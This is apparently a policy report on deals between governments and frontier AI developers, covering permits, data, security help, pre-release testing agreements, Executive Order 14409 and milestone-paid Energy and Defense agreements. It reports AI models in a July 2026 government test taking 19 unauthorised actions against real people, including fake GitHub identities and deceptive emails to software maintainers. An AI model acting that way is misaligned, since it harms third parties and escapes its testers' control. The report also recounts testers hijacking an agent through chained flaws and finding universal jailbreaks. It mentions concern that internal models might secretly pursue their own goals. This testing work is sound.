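Faster permits could be worth more than either. If a data centre opened early enough to give the company an extra $200 million of computing, the company could earn the example's $300 million margin, which is more than the gap. This assumes that only the permit is delaying the project, which may also be waiting for chips, turbines or a grid connection. An agency can speed up a permit by assigning more staff to the application, setting deadlines and running several reviews at once. The public loses little from this unless the reviews become less thorough, in which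 case it could lose a lot.

No agency can waive requirements set by Congress, and states and local governments issue many of the permits needed for data centres outside federal land. Tying a permit to a partnership is also legally risky because an agency has to decide applications on the grounds in the relevant law. A rejected company could sue if a competitor got a permit by agreeing to unrelated safety tests.

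Scientific data cost little to copy, and some of the government's data exist nowhere else, such as detailed records of experiments at national laboratories. These data could help a developer that wants to sell AI tools to scientists, although anyone can already download much of what the government publishes. A laboratory can share unpublished data under a CRADA and keep commercially valuable results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. The main harm to the public would come from giving one company exclusive use of data that taxpayers funded. Privacy law also restricts the sharing of personal records, including those that would be most useful for medicine.

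Classified data are less valuable commercially than they may seem. The company could use them only on approved systems with cleared staff, and a model trained on them would probably be classified too, so the company could not use it in an ordinary product. The data are more useful for specific safety questions. For example, the nuclear agency that worked with Anthropic on its classifier could judge which conversations were dangerous without giving the company a collection of weapons designs.

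Help against state-backed theft is probably the best inducement on the list. Intelligence agencies have knowledge about who is trying to break in that a developer can't get by hiring excellent security engineers. To use invented numbers, if a stolen model would cost the company $10 billion, help that reduced the chance of theft by three percentage points would be worth $300 million. No one has good estimates of the real numbers. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how a government could promote the security of models and research secrets.

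Protecting a model from theft also benefits the public, because a thief could use it for cyberattacks or remove its safeguards. Agencies already share threat information with companies and can brief cleared employees on classified threats. Agencies need a company's consent to monitor its network, and some companies will hesitate to give it because officials watching for intruders may also see trade secrets. The government mostly gives up the time of analysts, who are in short supply, and it risks revealing how it learned about an attacker.

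Liability protection could be worth billions to a company that fears a catastrophe or a long series of lawsuits. It is also the inducement most likely to make the public less safe, because someone still bears the loss when a protected product causes harm, and a company that does not expect to pay has less reason to be careful. Agencies have only narrow powers to offer this protection. The Department of Homeland Security can limit liability for anti-terrorism technologies it has approved, and some agencies can cover contractors against unusually hazardous risks. Federal budget law otherwise forbids most open-ended promises to pay for losses. General immunity for AI developers would need an act of Congress.

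Antitrust clearance matters when competitors work together, because developers that share test results or warnings about attackers may worry that a court will see collusion. The Justice Department can state in a letter that it does not currently intend to challenge a plan, but the letter does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs. Companies that notify the government of a joint research venture can also limit any antitrust damages they owe to the actual harm, instead of three times that amount.

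For routine safety research this is a modest benefit, since the legal risk is probably already low. It would be worth much more if developers wanted to slow down together. Mowshowitz's understanding is that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would limit the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry did. But an agreement among competitors to delay products is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent, and a letter would offer little reassurance. The public would also have to trust that the companies were delaying for safety and not to keep prices high.

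Knowing early what the government will want to buy helps a company decide what to build. Agencies can publish their plans and discuss general needs with industry at almost no cost. But under long-standing purchasing principles, they cannot give one bidder specific information that they keep from the others, and a company that helps write the requirements may lose the right to compete. Agencies should therefore share with all companies most of what they can lawfully tell any one of them.

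Finally, work with a public purpose can attract staff who would not move for more money. A researcher with valuable shares in an AI company may prefer a year on nuclear safety or drug discovery to another year on a coding product. An agency needs no special authority to offer interesting work, but it cannot guarantee that employees will welcome it. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven, which analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew the contract.

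The people in charge may also care about a project's purpose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its mission alongside shareholder returns, and its founders control just over half the votes through a special share. They could accept a project that loses $280 million, about a day and a half of revenue at the third-quarter rate, because they thought it was important. An agency should not count on this, but it may explain some deals that look irrational under the formula.

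The agency that wants a partnership rarely controls the best incentives. CAISI can test models, but it cannot issue environmental permits, give antitrust advice or direct intelligence agencies to protect a company. Someone in the White House would usually have to put together a serious offer, and Congress would have to approve the most expensive parts.

### Trading visibility for public resources

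*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, suggests that a company could share information with the government about models it uses only internally. In return, the company could receive access to energy and better security.

Governments have good reasons to want this information. A company's most capable model may spend months speeding up its own research before customers see it, and some models may never go on sale. Stix and colleagues worry that such a model could secretly pursue its own goals while helping to build its successor, and that a company could gain enormous economic and political power before anyone outside noticed. They recommend that, before using an advanced model internally, developers write a report on its capabilities, test results and safety measures and share it with relevant agencies.

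The exchange is an example of a possible partnership, with no prices or detailed terms. The participation condition suggests that a company should give up much less for it than for a research project. A report takes some staff time but hardly any computing power, so the company forgoes little margin. The main drawback is the risk of disclosure, which could be serious because a leak might show competitors how far ahead the company is. Strong limits on who can read the report might therefore do more to persuade a developer than a large reward.

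One objection is that companies owe the government this information anyway, so a company that builds something that could endanger the public should not expect electricity in return for reporting it. Rewarding disclosure might even encourage companies to hold back information they would otherwise have volunteered. Stix and colleagues' own research gives the objection some support. Their review of industries such as pesticides and new chemicals found that risk evaluation and the sharing of safety information were common themes. They also examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and Europe, and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could cover internal use.

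But the law does not clearly require companies to share the report, even if it can be read that way, and a moral duty to share it does not ensure that officials receive it. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries contain less than Stix and colleagues want, and the law does not require companies to send them to the federal agencies that know most about weapons and cyberattacks. Until a federal law requires more, a government may learn less if it refuses to offer companies anything in return.

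The objection is much stronger against offering electricity than against offering security. Protecting an internal model from theft reduces the danger that made the government want the information, so it would be worth doing even if the company gave nothing in return. Extra electricity helps the company build more powerful models sooner and gives an advantage to the few developers large enough to have something worth disclosing. Providing that electricity in exchange for a report that takes little effort to write would be hard to justify.

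Governments would make better use of scarce public resources by paying for work beyond basic disclosure, such as keeping engineers available to help government evaluators or running expensive tests that an agency has designed. The agreement should also end rewards for disclosure once a law requires the same information. Otherwise, companies that benefit from the exchange would have a reason to oppose the law.

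## Agreeing to let government test models before release

Frontier developers already show governments some of their unreleased models without getting electricity or anything else scarce in return. Under a voluntary testing agreement, the government's specialists tell the developer what they find, but little or no money changes hands. The agreement therefore meets the participation condition only if the testing itself or the government's goodwill is worth more to the company than the staff time and the risk of leaks and delay.

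The company provides the model, sometimes with its safeguards reduced, and engineers who can explain how to get the best performance from it. Without the engineers' help, testers may conclude that a model can't do something when they have only set it up badly.

Government officials can offer knowledge that a company would find hard to buy, because even a company that hires biologists and hackers cannot hire a current official who knows from classified work which steps in building a weapon are hardest for an amateur. According to NIST, evaluators from across the government can take part in CAISI's tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, gives regular feedback. Because of secrecy, an official may be able to warn the company that an answer is dangerous but not explain why, which makes the problem harder to fix.

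### The American agreements, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two American agreements, each a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI the following year. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release, do research with the companies, and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

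CAISI later renegotiated these agreements to match the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which support testing in classified environments and brought the number of participating developers to five. In 2024, NIST emphasised research on safety risks and ways to reduce them as the purpose of the agreements, while the 2026 announcement is mostly about national security and international competition. Industry groups welcomed the expansion. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told Nextgov/FCW that CAISI was the right part of government to do this work.

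NIST's two announcements leave out most of the terms a lawyer would look for. They mention no fee, no minimum testing period, no duty to submit every major model and no duty to fix what the testers find. The 2026 announcement also does not state the legal form of the new agreements. Unless the full texts are stricter, a company could sign an agreement and then share a model the day before its release.

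The figure of more than 40 completed evaluations is hard to interpret because NIST does not list the models, the findings or any changes that followed. The best evidence that the testing works comes from the companies. In September 2025, OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI's testers then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

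Anthropic published a similar account that month. American and British testers had found a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across many dangerous questions, and Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards in response. These cases show that government testers can find serious problems that a developer's own staff have missed or dismissed, but they do not show how often testing leads to a fix, because both companies chose which cases to publish.

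### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the White House began seeking more than CAISI's informal arrangements. President Trump pulled a first draft of an executive order on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would slow American companies competing with Chinese ones. Under that draft, the government would have asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The order he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days and gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to design the process.

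The process starts with a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at cyberattack and defence. The agencies use it to set a threshold, and a model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Keeping the benchmark secret has some advantages, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on a published test, and attackers could learn from it which capabilities worry the government most. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

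The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects military networks, decides whether a particular model is covered. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. A developer can ask for a decision while still building the model. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, is consulted on the design of the process but is not among those the director must consult on individual decisions. This is odd, because CAISI was already the industry's main government contact for testing.

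The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA helps write the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. The checks would add some delay, but a wrong decision could hold up a harmless model or miss a dangerous one.

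Under the White House text, the developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Press reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, which may come later. If a company gave its partners the model two weeks before everyone else, the government could have it as much as 44 days before the public. The order sets no minimum period of access.

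Developers and officials together choose the trusted partners that get early access. This access is meant to let organisations such as banks and utilities find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers can use the same model. But early access is commercially valuable, and the order has no criteria for who should get it. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. The Center for American Progress warns in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that an administration could secretly give early access to its own party and deny it to the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but published criteria would make it harder.

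Government access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the details to the framework and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Arnold & Porter noted in June that several legal protections were unsettled, including whether freedom of information requests could be used to obtain what companies shared. One law that might protect companies was due to expire at the end of September.

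The order bars mandatory licensing and preclearance, but it does not address what might happen to a company that declines to take part.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August, the White House briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and those present agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Sources told Axios that only participating companies would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it.

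The known details come from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. The framework reportedly applies to closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials from several agencies will run the reviews, and they want to review models as close to launch as possible.

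Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate picture of what the public will get. But a company that learns of a serious problem two weeks before launch has little time to fix it and strong reasons to launch anyway. Late testing also misses the months when the company's own staff use the model, the period that most worries Stix and colleagues. One reported term would partly address this by keeping the model in a high-security environment during the review, with detailed access logs and limited access for the company's employees. For a developer that uses its newest model to write code and run research, losing access for a month could cost more than the testing.

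The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is a large gap because it excludes the Chinese models closest to the American frontier. The effect on American companies that release open models is less clear. They avoid a review and could use the time to catch up, but some told Nolan that they did not know whether they were allowed to submit a model and feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval.

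Smaller developers complain more broadly that a few dominant companies are shaping the rules in private. A company that was not at the briefing has to decide whether to join a scheme whose rules it cannot read. If trusted partners and government customers come to expect a review, the company could lose business by staying out, and it had no chance to argue for terms that a company with 50 employees could meet. The complaint is partly speculative, because nobody has yet shown that a customer chose a product on this basis. Some smaller companies also attended the briefing. The secrecy is still hard to defend, since the White House could publish the eligibility rules and keep the benchmark classified.

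The White House does not seem to have answered this complaint directly, and it declined to comment to Axios on the decision to keep the framework private. In June, before the framework existed, an official told Quartz (2026) that the administration was working with frontier labs on "shared approaches", but working with those labs does not help companies that were not invited.

### Two OpenAI releases under review

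The government's reviews began before the framework was ready. In June, after the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had planned to release the model widely on 26 June. It offered a limited preview instead and delayed the wide release by about two weeks, to 9 July.

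OpenAI complied reluctantly, saying in a statement that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (WCCB Charlotte, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*).

The review of GPT-6 Astra went more smoothly. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI said it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it promised to test the model with government agencies. The US government was among a small group of early testers with full access to Astra's cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed the review and called it a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as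 AI advances* (2026).

This is encouraging, but Altman had good reason to be polite about officials who could delay his next product. Astra was also an easy case because OpenAI had already slowed the release under its own rules, so the review could take place during that delay. A harder case would be a company that considers its model safe and wants to launch on Monday, while the government wants another month. GPT-5.6 came closer to that, and OpenAI gave way.

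### Britain's agreements and published tests

Britain's AI Security Institute has been testing frontier models for longer than CAISI, and its early experience shows that a general promise of access doesn't guarantee it. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of them had not given the British institute that access, and that Google DeepMind had gone furthest toward providing it.

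Cooperation improved later, partly because the institute had built a team whose findings companies could use. Britain signed broader memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, which are no more binding than its MOU with Google DeepMind. The Google DeepMind MOU leaves much about "priority access" unspecified, including how many days the testers get, whether they receive a version without safeguards, and whether the company will wait for their results.

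Britain has published more of its findings than the United States. In late 2024, the two institutes released joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. They found that o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model in the comparison. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covered many more models. Its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined, but the time needed to find one rose about fortyfold between two models released six months apart. Outsiders can learn from these results, but not from CAISI's count of evaluations, that safeguards are improving and remain breakable.

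Government testing can cause harm. In July 2026, the British institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintained real software. Nolan reports that the institute does not fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets, and that it is building network controls and live monitoring to catch such behaviour sooner.

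The institute deserves credit for publishing this, and developers have had similar accidents in their own tests. Agreements should still plan for such accidents, because a model without safeguards is more dangerous than the product customers will get. They should settle who secures the test environment, who can stop a test, and who pays if a model attacks a third party's computer.

British access also depends on decisions in Washington. Axios could not establish whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners under the American framework, and Conner asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing unreleased models with them at all. If it does, Britain could lose early access to American models even if neither Britain nor the companies wanted to end their agreements.

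### Why companies join without payment

Testing costs a developer little compared with the $200 million research project in the earlier example. It takes some engineers and a small amount of computing power, so the company gives up little profit. In return, it gets free work from specialists who may find a flaw before criminals or journalists do. Taking part may also reassure customers and give the company a say in how the tests develop. Arnold & Porter advises developers to watch these voluntary standards closely, because they could later become legal requirements or conditions for government contracts.

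Delay is potentially the largest cost. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, 30 days of revenue is about $5.5 billion. If a new model would raise revenue by 10 percent, releasing it 30 days late would cost about $550 million in sales. The same review would cost almost nothing if it took place during the company's own safety tests. A government that wants companies to keep volunteering should therefore start early, work alongside the company's testers and finish on the promised day. Getting competitors to join also helps, because a company loses fewer customers when its rivals have to wait too.

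Companies may also take part because they fear the consequences of refusing. Altman told his staff in June that a limited preview was the best way to get GPT-5.6 widely released as soon as possible, according to The Information. A source quoted by Tom's Hardware said that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress concludes that the system is voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes it as involuntary preapproval.

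This cannot be the whole explanation, because all five developers had signed agreements with CAISI before the government used export controls on Anthropic's models in June. They may have hoped to avoid regulation, but they were not responding to that particular threat. Since June, it has been much harder to tell willing cooperation from caution. Yellow's *OpenAI Agrees To Let The Government Test Its AI Before Release* reported that OpenAI's George Osborne said the company would join the new framework without waiting for regulators to ask, but a company that felt threatened might well say the same.

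### How much a voluntary agreement can support

An agreement that either side can leave is probably good enough for learning what models can do. Developers have taken part for two years, under two administrations, and the testing has led to fixes. The James Madison Institute argues for keeping this arrangement. Under its proposal, companies would share models that have new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. The institute fears that any stronger power to hold up a release would eventually become a political weapon.

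Such an agreement is much weaker as a way to stop a dangerous release. A company has the most reason to leave when testers find something that would delay an important product. The government would then need some other power to stop the release, and the order does not provide one. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block any attempt to require permits without a basis in an existing law. Officials can still pressure companies through powers that Congress created for other purposes, but then companies cannot know the rules in advance, and the public cannot tell whether the government is treating competitors equally.

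The government can leave too, or do less than it promised. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the order. A developer that joined partly to show the public an independent assessment would lose that benefit during the pause.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts. This would answer part of the James Madison Institute's worry about political abuse, since a company could challenge a decision that officials now make in private. Testers could keep looking for flaws with a company's help under the voluntary agreements, and the company would know that a disagreement over release would go to a judge under published rules.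 But developers might share less with testers whose findings could be used against them, so the law would probably also have to require access to the most capable models.

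## Using flexible agreements that pay for milestones

A company may let officials test its model for free, but it is unlikely to spend a year building a tool for them unpaid. A US agency that wants to pay for such work without following the standard purchasing rules can use an other transaction (OT). The name comes from the 1958 law that created NASA, which let it make contracts, leases and "other transactions". Because the law mainly defines an OT by what it is not, the two sides can negotiate most of the terms. According to Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026), these include rights to intellectual property and data, which are among the harder problems with ordinary contracts.

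If an other transaction (OT) agreement uses milestone payments, the company has a reason to finish the work cheaply, and the government has less need to check the company's accounts.

### What the law allows

The Defense Department's most relevant power covers prototypes. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, an agreement has to meet one of four conditions:

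- A nontraditional defence contractor or a nonprofit research institution plays a significant part.
- All the significant participants are nontraditional contractors or small businesses.
- Non-federal sources pay at least a third of the cost.
- A senior procurement official finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

Companies need to share costs only if they can't qualify another way. OpenAI and Anthropic probably count as nontraditional contractors, so they could take part without sharing costs. A traditional contractor can also avoid paying the one-third share by giving a nontraditional company a significant role.

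The statute's definition of a prototype project includes pilots of commercial technology and demonstrations that a technology is useful in operations, so connecting an existing AI model to military data could qualify. For projects above $100 million, a senior official must find that using an other-transaction (OT) agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, the official must find that it is essential to critical national security objectives, and the department must give Congress 30 days' notice.

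A department can move from a successful prototype to production without a new competition, provided that it chose the participants competitively and they completed the prototype. That opportunity may be worth much more to a company than the prototype payments. The danger for the public is that companies compete for a $20 million prototype before anyone knows what the final product will cost, and the department then negotiates a $500 million production deal with only one of them. The department can protect itself by funding two prototypes and choosing between them.

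In December 2025, Congress widened a similar shortcut for companies that win an open call for proposals. According to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the shortcut now covers all commercial products and services, not only innovative ones, but officials must still justify skipping a competition.

Other transaction agreements are still subject to some oversight. A defence prototype agreement that pays more than $5 million must normally let the Government Accountability Office examine the company's records, unless the company has had no other agreement with a government audit clause in the past year. The public sees less, because the U.S. Code exempts some of the information companies submit from freedom of information requests for five years.

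The Energy Secretary can use the Defense Secretary's authority for research OTs, with some exceptions, under a separate section of the U.S. Code, *Contracts, leases, etc., with public agencies and private organizations and persons*. A company does not have to be a nontraditional contractor to take part, but this authority does not include the Defense Department's shortcut to production.

Cost sharing is also more common at the Energy Department. The U.S. Code's *Cost sharing* section normally requires non-federal sources to pay at least 20 percent of research and development costs, except for basic research. A company that pays this share itself and finishes a $24 million project exactly on budget would receive at most $19.2 million, losing at least $4.8 million.

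A company's incentives under an OT depend on the payment terms. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), written for the Genesis Mission, includes two versions of the main agreement. One pays for milestones. The other advances money for allowable costs and requires the company to refund anything left over. This second version gives the company little more reason to economise than a cost-plus contract does, and it provides no fee.

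### The Energy Department's sample agreement

The milestone version leaves the prices and most dates blank, but its terms show how the department divides the risk. Its central table has four milestones: signing agreements among the project's partners, preparing the data, creating an AI model, and closing out the project. Each has spaces for the deadline, the estimated total cost, the federal payment and the company's share. The most important part is a bracketed instruction to insert the performance characteristics of a successful model, because what the government gets for its money depends on how well those are specified.

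When the company delivers a milestone, the department has ten business days to accept or reject it in writing. It may not withhold acceptance unreasonably, and if it rejects the work, it must describe what is wrong and give the company a chance to fix it. But silence does not count as acceptance. If officials miss the deadline, the government is not liable under the agreement, and the company can't ask for payment until they answer.

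After acceptance, the company sends a payment request with its reports and a list of any inventions. The department then has 30 calendar days to pay. Even if everyone is punctual, the company gets paid about six weeks after delivering the work.

After six months, the department decides whether to continue the project. Before that decision, the company submits a self-assessment that compares its progress, spending and schedule with the plan. This review lets the government leave a weak project early, but it also means the company cannot count on payments for later milestones when deciding whether to hire people or reserve computing power. Those payments also depend on Congress providing the money.

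Where the department requires a cost share, the company can pay it in cash or in kind. A company with spare computing power might cover its share fairly cheaply by contributing some of it. The shared costs must follow federal cost principles unless the two sides agree otherwise before the first milestone is complete. Auditors also get access to all records relevant to the research. A company that chose an OT to avoid government accounting should negotiate these terms before signing.

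The sample agreement has strict checks for foreign involvement. Foreign companies need a waiver to take part, and a country of concern, such as China or Russia, may not own or control any participant. Lead researchers must disclose their foreign connections and other sources of funding, and new lead researchers need approval before they start. All the work must take place in the United States unless the department agrees otherwise. If the department finds a serious risk that the company cannot fix, it can withhold a payment, take one back or end the agreement, and the company cannot appeal the security review. The agreement does not generally ban foreign researchers, though, so an AI company can staff this work more easily than classified work.

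Either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. If the department does so, the company can ask for part of the price of the unfinished milestone, but an official decides how much to pay, if anything. The department can also end the agreement if the company misses a milestone deadline. The company can appeal a termination only to a more senior official in the same department, whose decision is final within the department. The company must also cover the government's legal liability from the project, except where the government was at fault.

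These terms favour the government. A start-up that wants public money and a first customer can reasonably accept them, but a frontier developer has less reason to. The developer's right to leave also limits what the government gains, because the company could drop the project if it finds a more profitable use for its engineers.

### Who ends up with the data, code and weights

Under the sample agreement, a company can normally keep the patents on its inventions. The government gets a permanent free licence to use them for its own purposes, including on the American Science Cloud, a shared platform for scientific data and AI models. The company can lose a patent if it fails to report the invention in time or has products based on it made abroad without permission. The government can also require the company to license an invention that the company is not putting to use.

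Patents are probably less important to an AI company than its model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The sample agreement treats weights, code and datasets as data, and the company's rights depend on which data appendix it signs.

Under the open appendix, the government gets unlimited rights in everything the company delivers, so it could publish the weights. The proprietary appendix lets the company protect new datasets and model data for an agreed number of years, during which only the government, its contractors and its laboratories can use them. After that, the government's rights become unlimited. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, the department usually starts with unlimited rights, so a developer that wants the proprietary appendix should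 ask for it early.

The proprietary appendix also provides no marking for privately developed software. It lets a company mark confidential data that it developed at its own expense, but that category excludes software, which the appendix defines separately. A developer should resolve this gap before it delivers an existing model or its code.

The parties to a project also sign agreements with each other. The template for agreements between a company and a national laboratory is the AI Bridge Agreement, under which each side does its own work and no money changes hands. A data use agreement then gives each side ownership of what it develops alone and joint ownership of what they develop together.

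Special terms cover fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. The parties can give ownership of the new weights to whichever of them developed the model, own the weights jointly, or split ownership so that the laboratory owns the model's design and training code while the company owns the weights. They must also choose who may deploy the fine-tuned model. If they give that right to the laboratory and the department, the company may keep using the model but cannot distribute it to customers.

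| What the project uses or creates | Who owns it | What the government can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's existing model, under the data use agreement | The company | Use it for the project, but not afterwards without a separate licence |
| New data and models delivered under the open appendix | The company can claim copyright | Anything, including publishing them |
| New data and models protected under the proprietary appendix | The company can claim copyright | Use them internally for an agreed period, then anything |
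| A model that the company and a laboratory fine-tune together | The parties choose | Use it, and distribute it on terms that depend on who may deploy it |
| Anything created under a bridge agreement without a data use agreement | Each side can claim copyright | Anything, and the public should eventually be able to use it too |

In the last arrangement, the two sides agree to release new model weights under an open-source licence, so a frontier developer should avoid it for anything based on its best model. It suits a public scientific dataset.

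Even if a laboratory owns the new weights it creates by fine-tuning a company's model, it still needs the company's permission to use the underlying model after the project ends. Without a licence, it would own a model that it is not allowed to run, so the parties should agree on one at the start.

The proprietary appendix also requires "U.S. First Deployment". For two years after the project ends, the company needs the department's approval to license its non-public results to foreign-owned companies. It might therefore be unable to sell a model to a British hospital group, although it may still release the model to everyone under a free licence. For a company with many foreign customers, this restriction could cost more than the milestone payments bring in.

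### A $30 million example

Suppose an agency offers $10 million for each of three milestones, due four, eight and 12 months after the start. The company spends $2 million a month, or $24 million in total, and contributes no cost share. The agency pays six weeks after each delivery, and the company keeps working while it waits.

| Month | What happens | Spent so far | Received so far | Company's cash exposure |
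|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Company delivers the first milestone | $8 million | $0 | $8 million |
| 5.5 | Just before the first payment | $11 million | $0 | $11 million |
| 5.5 | Just after the first payment | $11 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| 8 | Company delivers the second milestone | $16 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| 9.5 | Just before the second payment | $19 million | $10 million | $9 million |
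| 12 | Company delivers the third milestone | $24 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| 13.5 | Just after the third payment | $24 million | $30 million | None; it has made $6 million |

The company needs $11 million of its own money to earn a $6 million profit. A start-up could find it difficult to provide that much, but the sum is trivial for Anthropic. If the agency stops the project at the six-month review, the company will have spent $12 million and received $10 million.

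Suppose the agency rejects the second milestone two weeks after delivery. The company has spent $17 million and received $10 million, so it loses $7 million if it stops there. If the company instead spends three months and $6 million fixing the work, and the agency accepts the result, it can finish the project for a total of $30 million and break even. Its exposure would reach $16 million just before the delayed second payment.

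Continuing can make sense even though the company no longer expects a profit. The repair costs $6 million. If it succeeds, another $7 million of work brings in the remaining $20 million. A company with idle staff should continue if the repair has at least a 46 percent chance of working and the third milestone is certain to succeed.

A frontier developer could reach the opposite conclusion. In the earlier example of what a company gives up, each dollar of resources could bring in $2.50 of commercial revenue. The remaining $13 million of work would then displace $32.5 million of revenue in return for $20 million, so the company would do better to leave even if it were certain to pass. Milestone payments protect the government from paying for failure, but they do not keep a company on a project when it could earn more elsewhere.

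A badly specified milestone can be worse than a failed one because the agency may have to pay for work it can't use. Suppose the second milestone requires a model that correctly answers 90 percent of 500 published questions about reactor materials. The company could train the model on those questions, pass the test and collect $10 million for a tool that is useless in the laboratory. The agency could reduce this risk by keeping the test questions secret and trying the model on real work before accepting it.

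If the target is vague, such as a requirement only that the model be "useful to scientists", the company cannot predict whether officials will accept its work. If the company sees a one-in-five chance of an unfair rejection, a $10 million payment is worth only $8 million to it, and it will ask for a higher price. Even careful drafters can easily make mistakes. The Energy Department's sample requires the company to build its model in milestone 3 from data prepared in "Milestone 3", but the data preparation is milestone 2.

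Research often changes direction, so the two sides may find that even a clear milestone was the wrong target. Under the sample agreement, both must sign any change to the milestones. The agency can make such changes easier by setting only the next milestone in detail and agreeing with the company in advance on how to define the later ones.

The agency can also change the size of the payments. If it paid $5 million, $10 million and $15 million, it would risk less on early steps that produce nothing useful. But the company's exposure would reach $14 million just before the second payment, and the company would lose $12 million by stopping after the second milestone failed. A start-up may need larger early payments, while an agency dealing with a rich company can hold back more until the end.

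### The Pentagon's 2025 agreements

In summer 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic describes its award as a two-year prototype other transaction agreement with a $200 million ceiling. The ceiling limits what the Pentagon can pay but doesn't commit it to paying that much. According to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, the four awards would total $800 million only if the office used all its options. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award, it committed just under $2 million, or about 1 percent of the ceiling.

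Breaking Defense pointed out that even the full amount was small compared with the $40 billion OpenAI had raised in March 2025. The companies probably cared more about gaining a foothold in defence and learning what the military needs. Anthropic, for example, expected to develop prototypes fine-tuned on Defense Department data.

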